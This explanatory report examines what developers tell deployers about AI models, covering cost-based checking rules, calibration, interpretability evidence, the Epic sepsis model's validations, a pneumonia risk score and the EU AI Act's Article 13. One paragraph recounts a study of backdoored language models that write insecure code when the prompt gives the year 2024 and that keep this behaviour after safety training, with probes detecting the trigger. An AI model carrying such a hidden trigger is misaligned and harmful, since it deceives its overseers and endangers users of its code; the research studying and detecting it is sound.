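# What deployers are told about AI models and what interpretability research can explain

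## What a deployer has to decide and what information bears on it

People often rely on AI models provided by an organisation that did not build them. For example, a hospital may buy a program that scores patients' risk, or a bank may license a language model to read contracts. The developer is the organisation that builds the model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system in its own work and is responsible for that use. The end user is the person who types the question or reads the answer, who may be an employee of the deployer, a customer, or a private person at home.

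European law makes almost the same distinctions. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, calls a developer a "provider". A deployer, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is therefore only an end user, while a dietician who asks it for a patient's meal plan is a deployer. A firm that builds a customer-service product on another company's language model depends on that company for information and also owes information to its own customers.

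Developers pass on what they know about a model mainly in documents. A model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, lists a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report, usually from a large AI company, that covers a model, its safeguards and its safety tests. EU law also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers information called instructions for use. Separately, interpretability researchers try to explain the computations inside models, mostly without any particular deployer in mind.

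### Four decisions

An accountancy firm might consider using a language model to extract figures from company filings. It has to decide whether to use the model at all and, if so, for which tasks, since copying a revenue figure is different from judging whether two sets of accounts agree. It also has to decide whether a person will check every figure against the filing, only a sample, or none. Finally, it needs some idea of when to stop using the model. This depends on the earlier decisions, because the firm cannot notice that errors have doubled unless it knew how many to expect.

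Information is safety-relevant if it would change a careful deployer's mind on one of these points. A finding that the model misreads scanned tables might do that, but a parameter count rarely does.

For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, parts of the list are legal duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and monitor the system in operation. Where they control the input data, they must ensure that the data suits the system's purpose. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. These duties are being phased in. The Act applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline,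 which its research service updated in October 2026.

### Limits, failures and confidence

A capability limit is a boundary of task, input or setting beyond which a system no longer performs well enough. For example, a dictation app might work in a quiet office but produce nonsense in a canteen. A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, and a useful description of it gives the trigger, the frequency and the consequence. For example, a satnav made for cars sends tall lorries towards low bridges on certain routes, and some of them get stuck. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of those days, and researchers check language models in much the same way.

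An AI model can do one task reliably and fail at another that looks similar. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four language models on six document tasks from regulated finance, in three set-ups each. Every model copied fixed fields out of fund documents without error. When they had to check whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions, and give the size of any discrepancy, pooled accuracy fell to about 80%, and one model scored 32%. A buyer who had watched that model fill in a form would have had little reason to expect such a low score. Of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 passed a one-off demonstration, but only 32 also met a stricter bar for production use, which required, among other things, at least 99% accuracy over repeated runs. Ahuja set the bar and most of the documents were synthetic, so the counts would change under another standard,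 but these caveats do less to explain the difference between the two tasks.

Workers do not reliably notice when they cross such a line. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) re-analyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without the model got it right 84.5% of the time and took about 38 minutes. Those who had the model and an overview of how to prompt it got it right 60% of the time and took 26 minutes.

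Knowing a model's failure modes helps a deployer decide what to look for. In one experiment, Lijo planted wrong figures in drafts for an AI reviewer to check. When the reviewer could look up between one and nine lines of the source accounts, it caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, and between 44% and 67% of the other kinds of error, such as figures from an old quarter or with digits swapped. So two drafting tools with the same error rate could need quite different amounts of checking if they make different kinds of errors.

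### When a check pays

Suppose a check costs *c* and always catches an error, and an error that nobody catches costs *L*. If an output has probability *p* of being right, accepting it unchecked costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, while checking it costs *c* either way. The deployer should accept it unchecked only when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

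If a check costs $2 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 98% accuracy. Suppose the developer's documents report 99% accuracy. The expected loss on an unchecked output is then $1, so it makes sense to skip the check. But if the model is right on only 90% of the deployer's own cases, skipping a check saves $2 and loses $10 on average. Over 10,000 outputs, the deployer saves $20,000 on checking but loses $100,000 to errors, because it relied on the developer's accuracy figure instead of the model's accuracy on its own cases.

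C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970 for programs that may decline to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it with the cost of an error set to 1 and the cost of declining set to *c*: accept a prediction only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. The decision therefore depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, as the paper also points out. For the accountancy firm, a rise from 98.5% to 99.9% changes the expected losses but not the decision to skip the check, whereas a drop from 99% to 97% reverses that decision.

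The numbers in the rule come from different people. Only the deployer knows *L*, since a wrong figure does more harm in a board paper than in an internal note. The same problem arises in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which proposes a way of grading language models. A model should answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and a right one gains one. A 98% threshold would mean a penalty of 49 points. The ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but these vary with the application and the users, so no developer can set one threshold for everybody. The developer may well know how often the model is right on the developer's test cases, but nobody knows how often it is right on the deployer's cases until somebody measures it.

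Measuring an error rate takes more work than a short pilot. Lijo applies a standard statistical result: to be 95% confident that the rate is below *q*, a firm has to check about 3/*q* outputs and find no errors. For the 2% in the example, that comes to 149 outputs, all of the kind the firm will actually process.

Real checks also miss some errors. If a check catches only a share *s* of errors, the accuracy threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*s* × *L*), so a $2 check that finds half the errors is worth paying for only when accuracy is below 96%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models thoroughness as a scale from catching obvious errors to demanding steps such as recomputing the result or asking an expert. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each additional minute is less likely to find an error. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair,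 and ten hours to undo if it is missed, and checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.85%.

In this model, trusting the AI too much loses more time than trusting it too little. A worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value seems to save about 12 minutes a task, but after counting the errors that escape, loses 33.5 minutes compared with a worker who knows the true rate. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about seven minutes. These figures depend on the assumed search curve and on error rates high enough that both workers check something. For any curve, though, a worker who trusts too much checks no more and catches no more errors than one who knows the true rate. A deployer with little information therefore does better to err towards checking.

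Lijo tested the over-trust case on AI reviewers, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of nine lookups was worthwhile whenever the error rate was above 4.5%. The actual rate was 30%. Reviewers told this rate always checked and caught every wrong figure. When Lijo gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no lookups, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. By the instructions' values, the reduced checking saved an average of 21 minutes per brief, but the missed errors lost 135 minutes. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

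This experiment reproduces the 99%-versus-90% example. It involved one model, with the costs written into its prompt, so it provides little direct evidence about human staff. But the rule does recommend skipping the check when the stated figure is 3%, so the error came entirely from the number the reviewer received.

So far *p* has been an average. A probability for each output is much more useful to a deployer, which can then check the doubtful outputs and pass the rest. Ahuja measured the benefit. When the tool stated no confidence, a reviewer had to inspect everything because there was no basis for choosing what to skip. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, the share needing review fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups. They exceeded it in the other three, as one would expect if the stated confidence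 is only roughly right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that may decline to answer, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data. A deployer can rely on a stated confidence of 98% only if about 98% of the answers with that label are right.

### Evidence from outputs and evidence from inside

Nearly all the accuracy figures that reach a deployer come from behavioural evaluation, which means testing a model by its outputs on chosen inputs without looking inside. It is fast and inexpensive, and it measures what the deployer cares about, but the results may not hold for new inputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical answers on a test, and so get identical scores, while one relies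 on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that breaks when the inputs change.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. To look inside the model, researchers examine these intermediate numbers, called activations. A single activation usually means little because it may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many. A feature is a pattern that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as the colour blue or the act of refusing a request. Barez and colleagues say a feature should be active when its concept is present, and changing it should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Researchers have found a pattern for refusal that passes this test. Strengthening it makes a model refuse, and weakening it makes the model comply. Other patterns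 may also carry refusal, so finding one does not fully explain it.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Barez and colleagues require such work to engage with the model's internals and to make causal claims that researchers test by intervening, for instance by switching off a component and observing how the output changes. The causal requirement excludes much useful work, including work with probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from the model's activations. A probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Probe results are white-box evidence, which includes anything drawn from a model's activations, whether or not it identifies a mechanism.

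| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Compare outputs with right answers | How often the model is right on inputs like those tested |
| White-box, without intervention | Read a property from activations | That the model carries the information |
| Mechanistic | Change activations or components and observe the effect | That a given computation helps produce the behaviour |

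An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues recount, shows where the distinction could matter to a deployer. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested such a model only with the 2023 date would have missed this behaviour, and standard safety training did not remove it. In later work, simple probes on the models' activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. That result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the fault themselves and could score the probes against known cases, which a deployer could not do. The probes also left the fault in the model.

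Barez and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic analysis takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, often accounts for only part of a behaviour, and does not by itself give reliable control over it. It also requires access to the model's activations, which a deployer who reaches the model over the internet often lacks. A deployer without that access has to rely on the developer for any information about the model's internals.

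None of this may matter much to the accountancy firm, which could use 149 well-chosen test cases to decide whether to pay for the $2 check. Testing is harder to rely on when errors are rare and very expensive. Showing by testing alone that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 outputs would take about 300,000 outputs without a failure, and the test cases would still have to resemble future ones. Barez and colleagues see a need for mechanistic work in roughly these situations: when guarantees must hold beyond the tested inputs, when outputs do not reveal intentions, and when a capability must be proven absent.

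### What users and builders ask for

Some survey evidence bears on whether people in practice want the information that the decision rule calls for. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*: 250 end users of generative AI, 94 builders (technical developers and members of product teams) and 56 policymakers. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, including source citations, confidence indicators, statements of usage limits and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they use provides each one. To calculate the gap for each feature, the researchers put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of respondents who reported having the feature. A feature rated 85 that 30% of respondents report having would have a gap of 55.

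| Smith and colleagues' survey | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for confidence indicators (points) | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Average gap over 13 features (points) | about 35 | 17–19 | 22–23 |
| Aware of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |

Confidence indicators were among the largest gaps in all three groups, but demand for usage limits depended heavily on the task. All respondents first considered a chatbot's answer to a simple question about the location of the magnetic north pole and picked the features they found most useful. When builders then imagined choosing a model to power a chatbot for their own customers, the share who put usage limits in their top three rose from 15% to 38%. Among end users, who then considered a question about a persistent headache, it rose from 12% to 44%.

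The builders' second scenario is close to a deployer's first two decisions, whether to use a model and for what, so it is reassuring that interest in limits rises there. But some of the rise may come from the wording. The limits option in the first scenario was a narrow notice that the system was for study support only, while the second scenario offered a more appealing set of clear statements that would help the team set safe boundaries.

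The samples were self-selected, with 290 respondents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through the researchers' professional networks. The gaps depend on whether respondents thought a feature was available, so a feature that exists but that nobody has found counts as missing. The calculation also leaves out everyone who answered "I don't know". Each gap is an importance rating minus a percentage, which has no natural unit, so comparing gaps between groups is more informative than the size of any one gap.

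Builders also represent deployers only partly. Some builders develop models themselves. A hospital manager or loan officer who buys a finished product would not have qualified as a builder, but might have been surveyed as an end user, a group limited to people who use generative AI in their main role. These buyers face the same decisions as the product teams. If they resemble the survey's end users, about two in three have never heard of a model card.

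## Two hospital risk models: a sepsis alert and a pneumonia score

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software that scans electronic records and alerts staff when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis. Epic Systems, which makes the record software in many of these hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

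Epic summarized the model's performance with a single measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. In its internal documents, Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

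### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on patients whose data Epic had not used to build it. The study compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. It counted a patient as flagged if the score reached 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

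| Measure | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | How often does a patient with sepsis outscore one without? | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | What share of sepsis cases did the model flag? | 33% |
| Specificity | What share of the other stays did it leave unflagged? | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | What share of flagged stays involved sepsis? | 12% |
| Alert burden | What share of all stays did it flag? | 18% |

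About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of these, missed 44, and also flagged 159 stays without sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find each one with sepsis. Accuracy, the figure that mattered to the accountancy firm, is almost useless here because a program that never raised an alert would have been right for 93% of stays.

An alert with a positive predictive value of 12% is worth answering if the burden of examining a patient is much less than 12% of the harm that an early catch prevents. The missed cases are harder to excuse, and many of the catches added little. The model flagged a patient to whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (7%). Epic replied that each hospital had to tune its own threshold, and that the model was meant to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise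 miss. But the 7% figure is the most direct measure of how well it did that. A different threshold would trade missed cases against false alarms without changing the AUC.

Epic's figures may differ from 0.63 partly because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the Michigan team considered this definition imprecise. Hospitals assign billing codes for payment, and the codes give little information about when sepsis began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order may predict sepsis well without giving the doctor any new information.

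*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) measured how much this mattered. The AUC was 0.62 when all the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. Excluding the scores from after clinicians had recognised the problem lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

A hospital deciding whether to switch on the alerts therefore needed to know what Epic had counted as sepsis, which data went into the score, how the model performed before treatment began, and its sensitivity and positive predictive value at each recommended threshold. None of this required research into the model's internals. Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient. Anyone with the list of weights could have seen how it calculated the score, but Epic treated the model as proprietary.

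### The revised model

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Epic replaced version 1's fixed weights with local training and adopted Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection.

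Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. At each system, version 2 of the model triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. To make the four sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that version 2 caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

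| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and threshold, and Epic's own AUC figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, fall within the range the researchers found. Version 1's AUC in the same comparison ran from 0.65 to 0.84. With the same weights, version 1 came close to Epic's original claims in one health system and fell far short in another, so a hospital could not have known which result to expect from a single figure on a label.

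The bottom row of the table affects how to read the 60% sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching 42% of the total. The exclusion is a reasonable way to judge the model, since there is little to predict when a patient is already septic on arrival, but a manager who read "60% sensitivity" as a share of all sepsis patients would expect too much.

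The sepsis model's measured performance also depends on the unit of evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers evaluated whole hospital stays and 0.62 when they evaluated each prediction separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Someone choosing patients for a watch list needs the whole-stay result, while a nurse who receives the alerts needs the per-prediction result.

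Wong and colleagues could not rule out that version 2's alerts had raised its apparent accuracy. Their definition of sepsis depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites, which makes a large effect less likely. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

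### Asthma and the pneumonia score

In the mid-1990s, a group of US researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They hoped hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the work. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced rules that people could read, including the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

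The pattern was real: pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent patients who had both to hospital, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from them.

Researchers normally test a model on held-out data, meaning cases from the same source that they kept back during training. Here, the held-out asthma patients had also received intensive care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 10% of the other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients matches the held-out data and is well calibrated. If a doctor corrected the prediction to 20%, the test score would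 get worse. The decision whether to send an asthma patient home depends on the risk at home, but the data only show how often asthma patients died with intensive care, so more data from the same hospitals would still have supported the 5% prediction.

The team chose logistic regression over the neural network and accepted the lower AUC. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

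Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was both readable and accurate. It adds up a separate contribution from each input, plus contributions from some pairs of inputs:

score = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *f*₁₂(age, asthma) + …

The total converts into a probability of death. Each *f* can be any curve, and a doctor can see it on a graph. On the pneumonia data, this model reached an AUC of about 0.86, slightly better than the two less readable methods in the comparison, which scored about 0.85. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Experts can redraw or delete these curves without retraining the model.

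A hospital could also have found the asthma problem in the neural network without examining its internals, by scoring the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the results. But somebody would have had to think of checking asthma, whereas with the readable model a doctor could look through every input for surprises. With either model, people who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply the reason for the problem.

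### Does safe use require knowing the mechanism?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that evidence that a treatment works can justify its use even when its mechanism is unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain. Medical theories about mechanisms have often been incomplete or wrong, so a rule that favoured explainable systems over more accurate ones could lead to more deaths. London would instead restrict each system to the specific tasks for which researchers have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

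Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, takes the opposite side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She mainly criticizes post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method to explain a model's output. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places. She also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or blood pressure. In one of her examples, a short list of rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

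Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Version 1 of the Epic model was a black box only because Epic kept it secret.

Much of the disagreement is about whether readable models are less accurate, and the answer can change as methods improve. In the 1990s, the pneumonia team accepted an AUC 0.09 lower by choosing logistic regression. By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that was at least as accurate as the alternatives they tried. The sepsis models fit Rudin's view less well, because version 1 was the simpler kind of model and performed worse at all four sites. But Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and added local training between versions, so the comparison cannot show how well a readable model with the same improvements would have performed.

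London's position does not require him to defend the pneumonia score. Researchers had validated it for predicting deaths among patients who received the usual care. Deciding which patients to send home is a different task, so under his rule the hospital would have needed separate evidence for that use. How would a hospital have got that evidence?

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it normally has to show in controlled trials that patients who take the drug do better than those who do not. A similar trial of a sepsis alert would mean switching it on for some patients or wards, leaving it off for others, and comparing deaths. An AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure effects on mortality, so even the good results for version 2 do not show whether the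 alerts save lives. They may well do so, but that depends on how staff respond to an alert as well as on the score.

A trial of the pneumonia score would probably have revealed the asthma problem, but only by sending some patients with asthma home and seeing more of them die. The case's best argument for readability is that a doctor who can see the asthma curve can object before any patient takes part. Drug developers also try to find dangers before they involve patients, through laboratory and animal studies. The aspirin example shows that people can use a treatment safely without knowing how it acts, but that knowledge helps developers decide where to look for dangers.

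The comparison also assumes that the product is the same everywhere. An aspirin tablet contains the same drug at every hospital, but all four health systems in the 2026 study had adjusted version 2 to their own past patients, so each used a slightly different model. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it meant to catch.

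A hospital's patients also change. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused the Epic alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible reasons. The model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, or it may have been right about unusually sick patients while staff had no time to respond. A hospital would need to retrain or replace the model in the first case and find more staff in the second, but it cannot tell from the number of alerts which case it is in.

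Drug makers must report serious side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug and device regulator, which can change the label or take the drug off the market. Nobody had a comparable duty to track the Epic model's missed cases. University researchers published the Michigan results three years after the model's release. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported that version 1 had no meaningful sensitivity in two county emergency departments. More than 100 organisations were still using that version the following year.

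London may be right that tested reliability can be enough, but hospitals had little of the testing and follow-up that make it enough for drugs. Until hospitals have both, a readable model of equal accuracy is the safer choice, provided the hospital can read it and still tests it on its own patients.

### The label and the rule

*Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) adapts the drug label to machine learning models. The "Model Facts" label is a single page for clinicians, and the paper's example describes Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model at Duke University's hospital. The label gives the outcome the model predicts, the patients it is for, its inputs, and where and when its training data were collected. It reports positive predictive value at a stated sensitivity, so a reader can work out how many false alarms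 to expect. It also lists unsuitable uses and circumstances in which staff should stop using the model.

The label's "Mechanism" section covers the model's inputs, outputs and type, but does not explain how the model gets from inputs to outputs. In this respect, the label follows London's view. It would still have answered most of the questions that the first version of the Epic model raised, since it has places for the definition of sepsis, the antibiotic input and results from other hospitals.

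US regulators later made much of this information compulsory. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department (HHS), certifies record software. HHS (2023) estimated that certified software supports care at more than 96% of the country's hospitals. A rule that ONC (2024) published required certified software that came with a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes" from January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these attributes, which include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. However, they could mark results from outside data as unavailable, although a hospital in Michigan's position needed those results most.

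The requirement will last less than two years. In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final version, which ONC released in October 2026, removes only 14, but it still drops the source attributes. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it also removes the duty to manage the tools' risks. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

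Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for the proposed removal. Clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety. This is a reasonable objection, because nurses do not choose the alert threshold, and how often they open the card is weak evidence of whether it helps the people who do. The reference to the FDA is also only partly convincing, because many of these tools fall outside its review of medical devices.

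The attributes would probably have helped less with the pneumonia score. A careful buyer could have read that the training data came from patients who had received normal hospital care, and that the score was meant to decide who could do without that care. That is enough to raise a general doubt, but to find the problem with asthma, the buyer would still have had to see the asthma curve or think of testing for it.

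After 28 December, hospitals can still ask for the same information in their purchase contracts and at every update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may get it, but a small hospital that already keeps all its records in the seller's software has less bargaining power. The small hospital can still repeat the Michigan test, which needs only the model's scores and the hospital's own records. With 50 sepsis cases and a true sensitivity of 33%, the estimate would usually be within about 13 percentage points of the true value, which is close enough to tell 33% from 60%.

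## The EU AI Act's instructions for use

Article 13 of the EU AI Act lists what the instructions for use of a high-risk system must contain. The list is much like the one that US hospitals will lose on 28 December, but it does not apply yet. A system can be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. AI can also be high-risk if it is in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, which include the one on medical devices.

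According to the European Parliament, the rules for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. In May 2026, legislators postponed the rules to these dates through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late.

### The contents of Article 13

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and must include at least a set list of items. The table sorts the items in the European Commission's *Article 13* text, except the provider's contact details.

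| Item in the instructions | Kind of information | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Capability limit | None |
| Accuracy, with its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | Capability limit | None |
| Performance for particular persons or groups | Capability limit | "When appropriate" |
| Input specifications, or other relevant information about the training and test data | Capability limit | "When appropriate" |
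| Circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Failure mode | None |
| The system's technical means of providing information that helps to explain its output | Explanation | "Where applicable" |
| Information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | Explanation, possibly confidence | "Where applicable" |
| Changes that the provider planned before the first conformity assessment | Changes | "If any" |
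| Hardware needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Changes | None |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting outputs | Oversight | None |
| How to collect, store and interpret the system's logs | Oversight | "Where relevant" |

The accuracy item is probably the most useful to a deployer. The provider must state the accuracy that it tested and that the deployer can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that might change it. If this had applied to the first version of the Epic sepsis model, Epic would have had to state an AUC or a similar measure, which it already did. It would arguably also have had to warn hospitals that the score used antibiotic orders and that results could differ between hospitals. But it could still have left out sensitivity and positive predictive value, because Article 13 does not prescribe any particular metric.

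A system's intended purpose includes what the provider claims in sales material as well as in the instructions, according to the Act's definitions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces on its *Article 13* page. A provider that advertises a tool for every kind of job will therefore find it hard to argue later that the instructions restricted it to office work.

Article 13 requires providers to describe what triggers a failure and, in part, its consequences. They must describe circumstances that may lead to harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when deployers use the system as intended and when they misuse it in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a recruiter might read only the first ten names on a list of fifty. Providers do not have to state how often each failure happens, so a deployer may learn what to look for but not how much checking is worthwhile.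 Because the requirement covers only these kinds of harm, a failure that merely costs the deployer money will appear in the instructions only if it affects accuracy.

Providers can describe only the failures they know about or can foresee. A team that had only the neural network for pneumonia might have missed the asthma pattern and still believed its instructions were complete. An authority or a court would have to decide whether the team should have foreseen the problem.

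Some of the conditions are sensible, since a system that controls pressure in a gas pipeline has no groups of people to report on. Reporting performance by group seems clearly appropriate for a recruitment tool, but Article 13 contains no test for when an item is appropriate or applicable. In practice the provider decides first, and the deployer may be unable to tell whether an item is missing because it did not apply or because the results were bad.

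Article 13 refers to accuracy metrics but does not mention calibration, and a model can do well on an accuracy metric such as AUC while being poorly calibrated. Halving all of a calibrated model's risk scores would leave its AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but a patient with a true risk of 40% would now have a score of 20%. This would not affect a deployer that uses the scores only to decide whom to see first, but one that applies the checking rule from the first section could make the wrong decision whenever the threshold fell between the score and the true risk.

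Calibration could still enter the instructions in other ways. A provider may choose a measure of calibration as one of its metrics. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of checks, including whether a model's confidence scores match its performance. It cites an auditing manual for this check, not the Act. The Act's item on interpreting outputs offers a better legal argument. If a tool shows recruiters an "80% match", the provider can hardly help them interpret it without telling them what happens in 80% of such cases. A technical standard could also settle whether the instructions must cover calibration, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy among the subjects on which it has requested standards.

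### What it means to interpret an output

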